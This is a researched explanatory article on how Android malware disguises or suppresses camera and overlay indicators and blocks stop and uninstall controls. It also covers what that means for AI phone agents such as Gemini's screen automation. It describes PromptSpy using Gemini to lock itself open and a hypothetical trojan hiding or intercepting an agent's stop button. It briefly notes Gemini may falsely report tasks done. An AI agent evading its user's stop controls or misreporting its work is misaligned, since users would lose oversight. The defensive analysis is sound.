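Camouflage worked on every phone the researchers tested: the Galaxy S22, the Galaxy A52s 5G and both Pixels. Their test app drew an imitation status bar with a green battery symbol. The real indicator dot still appeared on top, but it looked like part of the battery. The method also worked on Android 13 and while another app was filming in the background.

The user study also had a second group of 22 people, whose phones showed the fake status bar. Only 3 of them recognised the indicator, compared with 14 of the 22 people with unaltered phones. The researchers assigned people to the two groups alternately and did not tell them what the study was about. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 41% to 83% for the normal dot and 3% to 35% for the disguised one. The intervals don't overlap, so the disguise clearly made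 a difference, though how large a difference is uncertain.

At least two people noticed the disguised dot because something on the screen changed. One saw the battery turn green when the camera app opened, and looked more closely. Another was switching between the front and back cameras and saw a green dot appear and disappear at the same time as the fake status bar. Most of the people who missed the dot on a normal phone said they had never noticed it in everyday use either.

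All the participants had opened the camera themselves, so they knew it was on without needing the dot. Spyware would turn on the camera while the owner was reading or typing, and neither figure measures how many people would notice then. An unexpected dot might attract more attention, but someone busy with a message has less reason to look at the top of the screen than someone trying out a camera. The researchers checked that the disguise worked during background filming but did not test that situation on participants.

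Google acknowledged the report as a possible misuse of accessibility access but did not class it as a software vulnerability. This is defensible for the camouflage, because System UI drew the dot correctly and in the right place, and the user had agreed to the accessibility service. But the dot is then only as trustworthy as the controls on accessibility access, which a dropper or a persuasive caller can get past. Choe and colleagues doubted that Android could restrict such overlays at a basic level, because Google's accessibility team firmly defended their legitimate uses. They decided not to publish their attack code.

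They suggest redesigning the indicator so that it can't blend into its surroundings, but they did not design or test a new one. A different colour probably wouldn't be enough, because an accessibility overlay can surround the dot with any colour or shape. A larger or moving notice would be harder to disguise, but it would also have to stay on the screen through an hour-long video call without irritating the user.

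### The overlay warning that never arrived

Android 8 introduced an overlay warning that appears in the notification shade, with an icon in the status bar if there is room. The user can tap the warning to open the settings and revoke the app's overlay permission. This warning is one of the few Android notices about deception on the screen rather than sensor use.

*Implication of Animation on Android Security* (Wang, Ling et al., 2022) showed that an app could keep using an overlay without Android's overlay warning becoming visible. The warning slides into view with an animation that starts slowly, and Android reverses the animation when the overlay is removed. An app can therefore repeatedly remove and replace its overlay, so that Android cancels the warning each time before any of it is visible. Most of the user's taps still land on the overlay.

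The researchers tested 30 phones from six makers, running Android 8 to 11, and could suppress the warning completely on all of them. Android 10 accidentally gave the attack more time, because it briefly delayed notifications while a new service for managing them started. It also lengthened the gap between one overlay and the next, so the overlay missed more taps.

To demonstrate the consequences, the researchers combined these overlays with a fake keyboard made of toasts. The toasts displayed the keys, while transparent overlays on top recorded where the user tapped. Thirty participants each typed ten random passwords of every length tested. The app fully recovered 88% of the eight-character passwords and 84.3% of the twelve-character ones.

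The same 30 people also typed passwords into Bank of America's app, with and without the attack running. One reported that the phone lagged, and nobody noticed anything suspicious. This is decent evidence that the flickering overlays and fake keyboard were hard to see. It is weaker evidence of the warning's value, because the researchers did not measure how many people would have noticed the warning, understood it and stopped typing if it had appeared. The participants were also young, with an average age of 25, and were typing passwords they had just been given.

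Wang and colleagues built a simple fix into Android 10 on a Pixel 2. The fix keeps the warning for a short time after an overlay disappears. If the same app draws another overlay in that time, the warning stays and finishes sliding into view. They report that this defeated the attack. Google's security team told them it had passed the findings on "for possible remediation", but it is unclear whether Android adopted this fix or another.

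Later changes to Android should limit the damage. A bank's app can now hide the transparent overlays that record the taps, and Android 12's limits on toasts should make the fake keyboard harder to keep on screen. Untrusted-touch blocking doesn't help, because these overlays don't pass the taps on.

The camera icon stays visible for at least five seconds, a protection that the overlay warning lacked. According to the Android Open Source Project, the location indicator in Android 17 stays visible for at least ten seconds. A minimum display time has almost no drawbacks, and it prevents an app from clearing a notice just by stopping and starting again.

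### LianSpy and the list of hidden icons

Spyware with enough access can change what Android shows. *LianSpy*, the original report on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes Android spyware that Kaspersky discovered in March 2024 and traced back to July 2021. The spyware recorded the screens of victims in Russia when they opened particular apps, such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and also collected their contacts and call logs.

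Android has a protected setting that lists icons to leave out of the status bar. LianSpy added an entry for screen casting to that list, which hid the icon that would have revealed a recording. It also used notification access to remove notifications about its own background activity, which it recognised by key phrases, some in Russian.

Accounts of this case differ on which notices disappeared. Kaspersky's *LianSpy*, an article for general readers, says root privileges let the spyware get around notices about the camera and microphone. (Root is the most powerful account on an Android phone, and owners don't normally have access to it.) The technical report mentions privacy indicators, but its example is screen recording, and the entry it identifies concerns casting. None of the commands it lists turns on the camera or microphone. LianSpy is therefore good evidence that real spyware has altered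 Android's settings to hide a notice, but not that it hid the green dot.

LianSpy could also take screenshots through a system command that requires root. According to Securelist, this left no trace of the capture, so there was no notice to suppress. Android's own rules leave similar gaps for ordinary apps. According to the Android Open Source Project, the new location dot appears only while an app counts as running in the foreground. An app may therefore have recently read the phone's location even if the user sees no dot.

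### Turning the camera dot off

The green dot can be switched off. Google delivers the code for the indicators to phones separately from the decision to enable them, which the Android Open Source Project gives as the reason for the switch. When the switch is off, System UI never registers for notifications of camera use, so an app can film without the dot appearing while the rest of the system works normally.

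After rooting a Galaxy S22, Choe and colleagues turned the switch off remotely, and the indicator disappeared in all ten camera apps they tried. They needed root access because Android stops ordinary apps from changing this setting. They call this requirement a notable limitation, and on an ordinary phone in 2024 it probably seemed like one.

The paper also mentions that the developers' "shell" account has permission to change the setting, and ToxicPanda 2.0 can now reach that account without rooting the phone. An attacker may therefore be able to disable the camera dot after the user carelessly grants one permission in the settings.

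The Morpheus spyware seems to have taken this path. In *New Android spyware Morpheus linked to Italian surveillance firm*, Paganini (2026) reports on an analysis by the Italian nonprofit Osservatorio Nessuno, which linked the spyware to the surveillance company IPS Intelligence. After the victim turns on its accessibility service, Morpheus shows a fake update and then a fake restart. Behind these screens, it gains developer access through wireless debugging, as ToxicPanda 2.0 does, and uses it to disable the camera and microphone indicators. It also disables Play Protect and several antivirus apps.

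Paganini does not identify the setting that Morpheus changes or the Android versions on which the change works. Google could have blocked the change on newer versions and left older phones exposed. Testing whether the developer account can still turn off the dot would take a few minutes on each version, and the result would be more useful than another demonstration on a rooted phone.

EDRi's *Inside Italy's low-cost spyware economy*, written with Osservatorio Nessuno, explains why vendors favour this approach. Expensive products such as Pegasus rely on secret flaws in a phone's software, while cheaper ones persuade the target to install an app. In one method, the target's mobile provider cuts the connection at the authorities' request, and a text message then offers an "update" that will supposedly restore it. The target is likely to be in a hurry to install it.

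Italian prosecutors authorised around 5,200 interceptions with such software in 2024, according to EDRi. The figure covers all spyware, so it doesn't measure how many phones had their indicators suppressed. But the technique has been used outside the laboratory. In November 2026, Paganini reported in *Fake Government App Exposes Italy's Expanding Spyware Surveillance Industry* that a fake Interior Ministry app had used Morpheus against asylum seekers in Italy.

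### What "secure system UI" has to guarantee

Engineers may call a notice secure because it belongs to the system's user interface (system UI). "Secure" can mean several things here, and a notice, including one that shows a phone agent is at work, may be secure in one sense but not in others.

| Guarantee | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system draws the notice | An app can't use the camera and simply leave out the dot | Another window covers the dot, or an app draws a lookalike |
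| The notice is at the top of the Z-order | A black bar can't cover the dot | A green battery beside the dot disguises it |
| Malware can't change the settings that control the notice | Spyware can't switch off the dot or add an icon to the hidden list | The phone cancels a notice too early, as with the overlay warning |
| The path to the display survives a compromised Android | Malware in control of Android can't block or erase the notice | The user misses the notice or doesn't understand it |

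The Galaxy S22 with One UI 4.1 had the first guarantee but lacked the second. The Pixels had both, but the green battery still fooled people because none of the four guarantees ensures that a person can tell the dot from its surroundings. The protection of settings also depends on which accounts may change them. If Android lets a developer account turn off the dot, anything that can impersonate a developer can turn it off too.

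The last guarantee is much harder to provide because Android draws its indicators with ordinary programs that rely on the rest of the operating system. Malware that controls the operating system can keep the dot from appearing, even if the dot is authentic, topmost and properly configured.

### Predator on a compromised iPhone

iPhones show a green dot when the camera is in use and an orange one when the microphone is, and legitimate apps can't suppress either. Avraham and Ke (2026), in *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, analysed a sample of Predator, commercial spyware used against politicians and activists.

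A program called SpringBoard manages the iPhone's home screen and draws the dots. Predator alters SpringBoard while it is running so that SpringBoard discards every report of camera or microphone use instead of acting on it. This single change stops both dots, and the rest of the phone works as usual. The sample also contained unused code that attacked the indicators more directly, which suggests that Predator's developers had found it simpler to block the reports than to hide the dots.

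Avraham and Ke, who work for the security company Jamf, stress that they did not find a new flaw in iOS. Predator can suppress the indicators only after something else has given it control of the phone's kernel, the core of the operating system. The Record's *Research* notes that Predator can infect a phone without the user tapping anything.

Predator's component for recording internet calls, however, can't hide the orange dot itself, so the operator has to activate the suppression separately beforehand. If the operator forgets, the dot stays visible. A dot on a compromised phone can therefore still be informative, but its absence is only weak evidence that the phone isn't recording.

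### SEPI: moving the indicator out of Android's reach

Choe and colleagues tried to build an indicator that would survive this kind of attack. Their prototype, SEPI (Security-Enhanced Privacy Indicator), uses two parts of a phone that Android doesn't control. One is the hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath Android and has more privileges than Android's kernel. The other is TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors with its own memory, which phones already use for jobs such as protecting copyrighted video. SEPI works as follows:

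1. To turn on the camera, Android has to write to a particular area of memory connected to the hardware. The hypervisor makes that area read-only, so every attempt to write there interrupts Android and passes control to the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor records that the camera is on, completes the write itself and lets Android continue.
3. A driver in Android's kernel asks the hypervisor once a second whether the camera or microphone is in use.
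4. If so, SEPI's programs in Android create a layer at the top of the Z-order and reserve protected memory for its picture.
5. TrustZone checks that the memory is protected and the layer is on top, then adds the indicator to the picture. If the check fails, it adds an alert instead.
6. Android sends the finished picture to the screen.

An app can't make SEPI's red dot transparent by altering the picture, because only TrustZone can access the memory that holds it. Detection also doesn't depend on Android's record of which app is using the camera. In a test with the green-battery disguise, the dot remained visible on top of the fake status bar.

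SEPI slowed the phone only slightly. The researchers ran a benchmark 30 times on each of two Galaxy A52s 5G phones while an app recorded video in the background. The phone running Android's own indicator averaged 8,182 points. The other phone, with that indicator turned off and SEPI running instead, averaged 7,912. The 3.3% drop therefore reflects the effect of replacing Android's indicator with SEPI. SEPI also added only about 630 lines of code to the hypervisor and TrustZone, where a mistake could compromise the whole phone.

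Creating, showing and later removing the indicator took a median of 20.92 milliseconds over 403 trials, which is too short for anyone to notice. About three trials took longer than 100 milliseconds. These figures exclude the wait for the driver to next poll the hypervisor, which can add as much as a second. That delay hardly matters for a video call, but when an app takes a single photograph, the dot could appear after the camera has finished.

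The paper presents SEPI as trustworthy even if malware takes over all of Android, but its discussion section acknowledges that the prototype falls short of this. Android still has to report that the camera is on, request the indicator and send the finished image to the screen, and malware in control of Android could block any of these steps. Against an Android equivalent of Predator, the hypervisor would detect the recording but might be unable to alert the user.

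The researchers propose two changes to close this gap. The hypervisor would contact TrustZone without going through Android, and TrustZone would be able to inspect the picture that reaches the display to check whether Android had shown the indicator. Both changes need the cooperation of companies such as Samsung and Qualcomm, whose software the researchers couldn't freely modify. As a stricter option, the hypervisor could block the camera altogether if the phone failed an integrity check when it started.

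SEPI doesn't solve the camouflage problem either. In the test, its red dot stood out beside a green battery icon, but an attacker could draw a red battery. The SEPI paper acknowledges this, and SEPI was not tested on users.

App windows cannot cover a separate light beside the camera, but software may still be able to keep the light off, depending on how the maker connects it. Choe and colleagues cite earlier work on MacBooks and iMacs in which researchers reprogrammed a small controller inside the camera and filmed with the warning light off. To prevent this, the light would have to draw its power from the same circuit as the camera, so that no software could turn on one without the other.

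## Malware that blocks the stop and uninstall buttons

Even an indicator that survives every attack only tells the phone's owner that something is wrong. The owner then has to stop the app, usually with buttons on a screen that malware with accessibility access can read, cover and tap. A stop control, meaning a button, gesture or key by which the user halts an agent or removes an app, works only if four things are true:

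- The user can reach it.
- The user's tap or key press arrives.
- The action takes effect without the cooperation of the app being stopped.
- Nothing reverses the action afterwards.

A button can be in plain view and still fail, because visibility guarantees none of the last three.

Some of Android's own controls fall short even on a phone without malware. Since Android 13, the notification shade has listed apps running a foreground service, a task that continues while the user does something else, with a Stop button beside each one. According to Android Developers' *Handle user-initiated stopping of apps running foreground services*, the button works regardless of which Android version the app was written for. The system removes the whole app from memory without needing the app's cooperation. But Android Developers also notes that the app's scheduled jobs and alarms still run on time, so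 the app can become active again without the user opening it. This keeps alarm clocks working but makes the button a weak defence against malware.

### PromptSpy's invisible rectangles

In February 2026 the security company ESET discovered PromptSpy, Android malware that lets an operator watch and control a phone remotely. It posed as a banking app called MorganArg, with an icon modelled on Chase's, and asked the user to turn on its accessibility service.

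When the user tries to uninstall PromptSpy or switch off that service, the malware looks for buttons whose labels contain words such as "stop", "end", "clear" and "Uninstall", and places a transparent rectangle over each one. The user still sees Android's own button, but the rectangle receives the tap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which analyses the same malware, notes that this makes the button seem unresponsive.

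This is the reverse of tapjacking, because the user means to press the button but the tap doesn't reach it. Untrusted-touch blocking can't help, since the rectangles let no taps through. ESET doesn't name the type of window, but accessibility overlays seem likely.

Searching for words works quite well with Android's button labels. "Force stop" appears on an app's settings page and "Clear all" in many versions of the recent-apps list. But the method is crude. "End" is also part of "Send", so the malware could disable harmless buttons too. ESET's examples are all in English, but the campaign seems to have targeted Argentina, where most phones are probably set to Spanish, so the full list may be longer.

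### How PromptSpy used Gemini to stay open

Users can also close an app by swiping it out of the recent-apps list. Some phones let them lock an app there, which adds a padlock and prevents the app from being easily swiped away or shut down by the system. The gesture for this varies between phone makers, so a fixed script would often fail. PromptSpy uses Google's AI model Gemini to work it out:

1. The malware shows a page with the message "Loading, please wait".
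2. Behind that page, its accessibility service opens the recent-apps list and collects the text, type and position of each item.
3. The malware sends this description to Gemini and asks how to lock the MorganArg app.
4. Gemini replies with a tap or swipe, which the accessibility service performs.
5. The malware sends back a description of the new screen, and the exchange continues until Gemini confirms that the app is locked.

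PromptSpy's prompt instructs Gemini to look for evidence on the screen that the job is done rather than guess. The malware keeps earlier messages so that Gemini can follow a task with several steps. The lock remains after a restart, and the malware starts itself when the phone boots.

ESET found the malware using Gemini only for this task and describes the prompt as fixed in the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a separate part of the program supplies the goal, and concluded that the developers probably intended other uses. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis, as Google's researchers look beyond the behavior ESET found to what the design would allow. In both accounts, the invisible rectangles work without Gemini.

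It is unclear whether PromptSpy ever reached a real victim. ESET had not seen it in the data that its security products report from users' devices, and considered it a possible proof of concept. However, four samples had reached the malware-scanning site VirusTotal from Argentina, and ESET identified a website, already offline, that had distributed them. By May, Google had disabled the assets associated with the operation. PromptSpy is therefore good evidence that malware can make a visible Uninstall button useless, but not that this is common.

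### Driving the user away from the settings

SaferRat, one of the banking trojans that Zimperium reported in April 2026, keeps the user from reaching the uninstall button. Its operator can send a command that turns on deletion protection. The malware then watches for signs that the user is heading to its page in the settings and automatically navigates elsewhere.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Impair Defenses* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes two common ways malware blocks its own removal. An accessibility service can trigger the phone's "home" action, which takes the user out of the settings, or its "back" action, which closes the page or the dialog asking the user to confirm removal. Assistive apps need the same actions for people who can't press the buttons themselves. According to the catalogue, the S.O.V.A. family goes to the home screen during an uninstall, and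 other families, including Crocodilus and GodFather, can also prevent removal.

SaferRat's method may make the victim suspicious sooner, because a settings page that keeps closing is harder to explain away than a button that doesn't respond. The victim still can't open the page, though.

RecruitRat, also described in the Zimperium report, relies mainly on hiding. It replaces its icon with a transparent image, so the user sees an empty space among the other apps. This doesn't affect the Uninstall button, so someone who finds the app in the settings may be able to remove it normally.

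### Device-administrator rights

ThreatFabric's *Sturnus* (2025) describes a banking trojan that obtains the device-administrator role and uses its accessibility service to keep the role. When the user opens a settings page where they could revoke it, Sturnus detects the controls and leaves the page. Until the user revokes the role, Android blocks both an ordinary uninstall and removal from a connected computer.

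In November 2025, ThreatFabric considered Sturnus fully functional but still in development or limited testing, with few samples and short campaigns in Southern and Central Europe.

MITRE ATT&CK notes that newer versions of Android let users deactivate an administrator app and uninstall it in one step. Users still have to reach the uninstall screen, so this may not help if malware forces them away from it.

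Shan, Neamtiu and Wang (2025), in *A Dynamic Approach for Detecting Device Administrator Abuse in Android*, looked for device administrator apps that users can't uninstall. Their tool ran 47,350 candidate apps and found 4,962 that used the device administrator role. The researchers checked these by hand on several phones and confirmed that 715, about one in seven, could not be uninstalled. The candidates were not a random sample, so the share among all Android apps could be very different. The researchers also warn that ransomware can use the role to leave victims no choice but to factory reset the phone, which erases it.

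### Apps that come back after removal

Arntz (2026), in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, reports that the RatHat trojan can restore its app after the user uninstalls it. The app first gains developer access through wireless debugging, as ToxicPanda 2.0 does, and uses that access to start a hidden program outside the app.

The user doesn't see that program in the list of apps. Poireault (2026) reports in *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* that the program runs commands with the developer account's rights and can disable or uninstall other apps, including security apps. A separate hidden program gives the attackers a lasting connection to the phone's debugging service. The user may follow every step correctly, see the app disappear and reasonably think the phone is clean.

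PromptSpy's operators can undo a stop more simply, by relaunching the malware remotely through Google's service for sending messages to apps, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. This works only while the app is installed, so it cannot undo an uninstall.

### The power key

No window can cover a physical key or intercept a press on it. But on many phones, holding the power key first opens a menu, and the user still has to tap "Restart" on the screen. On one AT&T phone, the user can get around this by holding the key until the phone restarts, which AT&T recommends when no prompt to restart appears.

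A restart interrupts the malware and removes its overlays, but PromptSpy starts again when the phone boots. The power key is therefore more useful for interrupting a fraudulent payment than for removing the app making it.

Users also need a reason to press the stop or uninstall button. Steele (2026), in *New Android malware uses fake low-battery warnings to steal financial data*, describes TZRat, a trojan that hides its activity behind a blank screen, a fake update or a low-battery warning. Someone who believes the battery is empty will probably plug the phone in and wait, while the phone is still on and the operator continues the attack.

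### Safe Mode

Restarting Android in Safe Mode keeps user-installed apps from running, so the malware can't draw rectangles, press "back" or monitor the settings. The user can then open the list of apps and uninstall the malware normally. ESET recommends this for PromptSpy, and MITRE ATT&CK advises teaching users how to do it.

The usual way into Safe Mode is through the on-screen power menu, which malware could in principle interfere with as it does with the settings. On a Pixel 6 or later, according to Google, the user holds the power and volume-up keys, then touches and holds "Power off" or "Restart" and taps "OK". Some phones can enter Safe Mode without the menu. Norton, for example, describes holding the volume-down key during start-up on certain older devices. User-installed apps haven't loaded at that point, so they can't interfere. The keys vary between phones, and a victim may have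 to look up the right combination on another device.

On Pixels, Safe Mode also turns on airplane mode. Google recommends turning airplane mode off to make calls and use Wi-Fi, which is sensible when looking for a faulty app. Someone removing spyware would do better to leave it on until they have finished, in case another part of the malware could still connect.

Safe Mode doesn't remove malware, so the malware returns at the next normal restart if the user fails to identify it. A transparent icon or a name like "Google Play Services" makes it harder to identify. The user may also have to revoke the app's administrator role before uninstalling it, though forced navigation should no longer prevent this. Malware that came with the phone is harder to remove because Safe Mode still runs factory-installed apps. Sophos has reported Android devices that shipped with malware in their firmware (built-in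 software).

RatHat's hidden program would normally end when the phone restarts, as other programs started through the developer account do, and in Safe Mode the app would not be running to start it again. Uninstalling RatHat in Safe Mode should therefore work better than uninstalling it during normal use, but neither Arntz nor Poireault reports testing this.

### Removal by Play Protect

According to Google's *On-device protections*, the Play Protect scanner scans phones daily, checks apps from every source, and can remove harmful ones and block them from being installed again. Because it can do this without the victim's help, ESET's claim that Safe Mode is the only way for a victim to remove PromptSpy is too strong.

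An overlay can't stop Play Protect from removing an app automatically, because that doesn't require a tap. But Google says Play Protect sometimes only notifies the user, who then has to tap the notification and "Uninstall". PromptSpy covers buttons with that label. Play Protect can also disable an app until the user uninstalls it, which should prevent the app from covering anything.

Play Protect first has to recognise the malware. Google and ESET both report that it protects against known versions of PromptSpy, but its protection against new versions is uncertain. Zimperium's April report found that traditional signature-based tools often had near-zero detection rates for four families of banking malware, though it gave no figure for Play Protect. Android Authority described a case in which a Play Protect scan found nothing harmful on a phone where an app had replaced the home screen and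 filled it with advertisements.

Malware may also try to switch the scanner off first, as Manic does. Automatic removal is most useful against malware that Google identifies before it gains that much control.

### Removal from a connected computer

A computer can uninstall an app through Android's developer tools, which Group-IB says can do this without a confirmation dialog on the phone. An invisible rectangle over the "Uninstall" button doesn't block the removal, because nobody has to press the button.

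Setting up the connection is harder. Unless the owner has done it before, they have to turn on debugging in the phone's settings and approve the computer on the phone's screen, and malware could interfere with both steps. Sturnus also monitors developer mode and debugging and reports any change to its operators, so the attempt could alert them. Even with a connection, Sturnus's administrator role would still block the removal. Safe Mode is easier for most people, but a technician may prefer to use a computer if the phone has already approved it.

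The owner should turn debugging off afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *THost9 Android RAT Pairs Packed Loader With ADB Worm* describes malware that searches networks for devices with an exposed debugging service and installs itself on those it can reach.

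## What the record means for agent indicators and stop controls

PromptSpy and SaferRat block the buttons people use against unwanted software. Users choose to run a phone agent, but they may still need to interrupt it, because it can misread a request, tap the wrong item or follow instructions someone else has planted in an app. Its notice and stop button share the screen with every other window. Their reliability depends largely on how the agent gains control over other apps, which it can do in two main ways.

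### Agents built on accessibility services

An accessibility service can read the screen and tap in other apps, which is most of what a phone agent needs. According to Android Authority's *Android's new Computer Control feature* (2025), an early prototype agent that Google demonstrated in its research project Astra captured the screen with Android's recording function and used accessibility access to tap and swipe. It found a document online, scrolled to the right passage and searched YouTube for related videos. It also occupied the whole phone while it worked, so an incoming call or an alarm could disrupt it.

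Other developers can build an agent the same way. Android doesn't seem to have an indicator for injected taps, so the developer has to supply one, such as a floating bubble with a stop button. The agent controls whether the bubble appears, what text it shows and what happens when the user taps it.

A legitimate agent of this kind has the same powers over the phone as the Manic trojan. An honest developer will make the stop button work, but Android can't ensure that it does. Anyone who takes over the agent's server also gains those powers.

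The user still has some controls that are built into Android. Turning off the accessibility service in the settings ends the agent's access, and the Stop button in the notification shade works if the agent runs as a foreground service. A well-behaved agent won't interfere with either control, but a hostile one could force the user out of the settings, as SaferRat does.

Google has been closing off accessibility access to agents, through Google Play's ban on most autonomous agents that use it and through Android 17's Advanced Protection. A general-purpose agent that relies on this access will therefore usually come from outside the store, and its developer may have to teach users how to allow restricted settings. A popular agent could make these steps, which scammers also teach, feel routine.

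### Gemini's screen automation

Google announced a different design in February 2026. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) described it as an early preview on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones. Users could hold the power button and ask Gemini to order food or book a ride. By November the feature had reached Britain, India and Japan. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had Gemini compare Uber fares to the airport, fill a grocery basket and repeat an old coffee order. The grocery and coffee orders took some back-and-forth, and Gemini left the final payment to the user.

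Gemini operates the app on a virtual display, a screen that the phone creates in software and shows only if the user asks to see it. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) calls this a "secure, virtual window". The user can do something else in the meantime.

If the user leaves the task view, a notification chip stays at the top of the screen. Google promises in *Android's Agentic Future* that the user can't dismiss it. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the controls. "View progress" opens a live picture of the virtual display, where "Take control" lets the user operate the app. The user can stop the task with the "Stop task" button in the notification or with two taps from the chat with Gemini.

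A careless swipe can't remove a chip that the user can't dismiss. Blocking dismissal doesn't by itself stop another app from covering the chip, and Google doesn't mention that problem in its description.

### How Computer Control works

Gemini's screen automation uses Computer Control, an Android framework that creates the virtual display and delivers the agent's taps to it. Google's *Android Computer Control* and Google's *VirtualDeviceManager*, two pages for developers, together describe a session as follows:

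1. An assistant that the phone maker has preloaded requests a session and names up to six target apps. It needs a permission that ordinary apps can't get, and it must be the phone's current default assistant.
2. The phone checks the assistant against a list of approved agents, and each target app against a list of approved apps and a list of forbidden ones.
3. Android shows a system dialog that asks the user to let this assistant operate this app.
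4. If the user agrees, Android opens the app on the virtual display.
5. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out the next step and sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It repeats this until the task is finished.
6. The assistant hands the app to the user if a step needs a person, such as confirming a payment.

Google has not published the list of target apps, but Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found it on ordinary phones. The stable version of Android had 114 entries on 12 November, and a test version had 20 more. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, which identifies the app's maker, so a trojan using DoorDash's name doesn't qualify. The list also determines which businesses can get orders through Gemini, which in India can order from Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy.

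Outsiders had worked out much of this from Android's code before Google documented it. Android Authority inspected a test version in October 2025, and the developer utzcoz (2026) published a longer reading of the code in March. Their findings mostly hold up, with some changes:

| Feature | Found by code inspection | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved permission | Only privileged apps can start a session | Confirmed, and the app must also be the default assistant |
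| Approved certificates | Android checks the agent's signing certificate | Google requires a list of approved agents but doesn't mention certificates |
| User approval | Allow once, always allow or refuse | Confirmed, with separate consent for each target app |
| Confinement | Android can keep the agent to the chosen app | Confirmed, for up to six approved apps |
| Sessions at one time | Five | One |
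| Employers' controls | None | Administrators can turn automation off |
| Permission prompts | Android blocks them on the virtual display | Not mentioned |
| Agent crashes or closes | Android ends the session | Not mentioned |

As of Android 17, the framework also prevents automation inside work profiles, the part of a phone that holds an employer's apps, according to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*.

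It is less clear whether an agent can work on a locked phone. This matters because an owner can't see the chip while the phone is in a pocket, however well Android protects it. Both code readings found that a session can't start while the phone is locked, although Android Authority noted that the virtual display can stay unlocked if the owner locks the phone later. In July, Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported code that could let trusted apps see and control the screen of a locked phone.

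### Five premises behind "the user can see and stop the agent"

Google's help page assures users that they can view, stop and take control of a task at any time. For that to hold when something has gone wrong, five premises have to be true:

1. The system draws the notice.
2. The notice reflects the real session, not the agent's own report of it.
3. No other app can cover or imitate the notice.
4. The user's tap on the stop button arrives.
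5. Stopping doesn't depend on the agent.

In the table, "documented" means Google's documentation or a published test supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry follows from code or from how Android treats similar windows.

| Premise | Agent built on an accessibility service | Gemini's screen automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System draws the notice | Inferred: no, the agent draws it | Inferred: yes, from a notification that the Google app posts |
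| 2. Notice reflects the real session | Inferred: no, it shows what the agent chooses | Inferred: the live view does, but the status text is probably Gemini's own |
| 3. No cover or imitation | Inferred: no, other apps can do both | Inferred: ordinary overlays can't cover the chip, but accessibility overlays can. Unknown: whether Google has added protection |
| 4. Stop tap arrives | Inferred: not if another accessibility overlay takes it | Inferred: the same weakness. Unknown: whether Google has protected the button |
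| 5. Stopping doesn't need the agent | Inferred: the agent's own button needs it. Documented: Android's Stop button doesn't | Inferred: Android can end the session alone. Unknown: whether "Stop task" makes it do so |

Gemini's design does better on most rows, but almost nothing in its column is documented.

The camera dot meets the first two premises because System UI draws it from the system's own record of camera access. Google calls the notice for Gemini's tasks a "live update notification". System UI draws ordinary notifications using text that the app supplies. If Gemini's notice works the same way, Android guarantees how it looks, but the text comes from Gemini.

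Google warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it isn't. "View progress" gives better evidence because Android copies the picture from the virtual display. However, utzcoz found that the agent's own app draws the window that shows the copy, so the user still relies on that app to show it unaltered.

Android keeps a record that doesn't pass through the agent. According to utzcoz, the system tracks which apps an agent is operating and sends the list to the home-screen app, which can mark those apps. An indicator chip based on that list would meet the second premise about as well as the camera dot does.

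Android Halo, Google's planned notice for agents in general, seems to be moving in a different direction. Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo* describes a subtle status display at the top of the screen for Gemini Spark and other supported agents. *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (Sharma, 2026) quotes Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, describing it as a place where the agent "can actually update you". Halo will be useful for routine questions, such as which pizza toppings to order, but because it carries the agent's own messages, it is poor evidence of what the agent is doing when something has gone wrong.

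Users may also be able to turn off Halo's icon. Android Authority's *Worried about status bar clutter with Android Halo?* (2026) reports a switch for this in a test version, and Google's *Class android.app.Notification* (2026) lists new notification options whose names refer to hiding an agent task's icon and visual alerts. The names don't show who may use these options. If a switch in the settings can hide the icon, a malicious accessibility service might be able to flip it. LianSpy has already hidden a different status icon by changing a setting.

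If the third and fourth premises hold, the notification is a safer place than the chat to stop a Gemini task. Android draws ordinary overlays below the chip and the notification's "Stop task" button, so they can't cover either. They can cover the chat, which is an ordinary app screen, unless the Google app has Android hide them there. Neither the notification nor the chat is safe from accessibility overlays, and there is no evidence that the chip shares the special layer that protects the camera dot.

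The fifth premise has the most encouraging evidence. The Android code change in e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server* moved the session into the central system process and left the agent's app with a limited set of operations, so Android can close the session even if the agent doesn't respond. utzcoz also describes a system warning that appears when an agent launches another app and has a "Stop" button that closes the virtual device directly.

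"Stop task" may work differently. A notification button normally sends its command to the app that posted the notification, and that app would then have to end the session. If the Google app had frozen, tapping the button might do nothing. Force-stopping the app should still work, because the session ends with the agent's process, but few people would think of that while an order is going wrong.

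No stop control can undo a step that the agent has already taken. Google notes that items may stay in the cart if the user abandons an order. That is harmless, but a message sent to a driver or a changed delivery address may not be.

### A malicious accessibility service during a Gemini task

Suppose someone installs a trojan from a fake streaming site and turns on its accessibility service. A week later, they ask Gemini to reorder their groceries, and they open a news app while they wait. Nobody appears to have published a test of this situation, so what follows is inference from Android's design and from what malware has done to other controls.

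The trojan can probably detect that a task has started, because Android notifies accessibility services when the interface changes. It could then cover the status bar with an accessibility overlay, hiding the chip while Gemini kept working. Camouflaging the chip might also work, as it did with the camera dot.

The user may remember the task anyway, pull down the notification shade and tap "Stop task". A transparent rectangle like PromptSpy's would intercept the tap. PromptSpy might cover this button even if its developers never considered Gemini, because the label contains the word "stop". The trojan could also close the shade each time it opened. In both cases the user would see a task that won't stop and would most likely blame Gemini.

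The trojan could press the buttons too. It could stop every task, which would be a nuisance. Pressing "Take control" would be more serious, since the live view passes touches to the app behind it, but the trojan would gain little because it can already open and operate the grocery app on the main screen.

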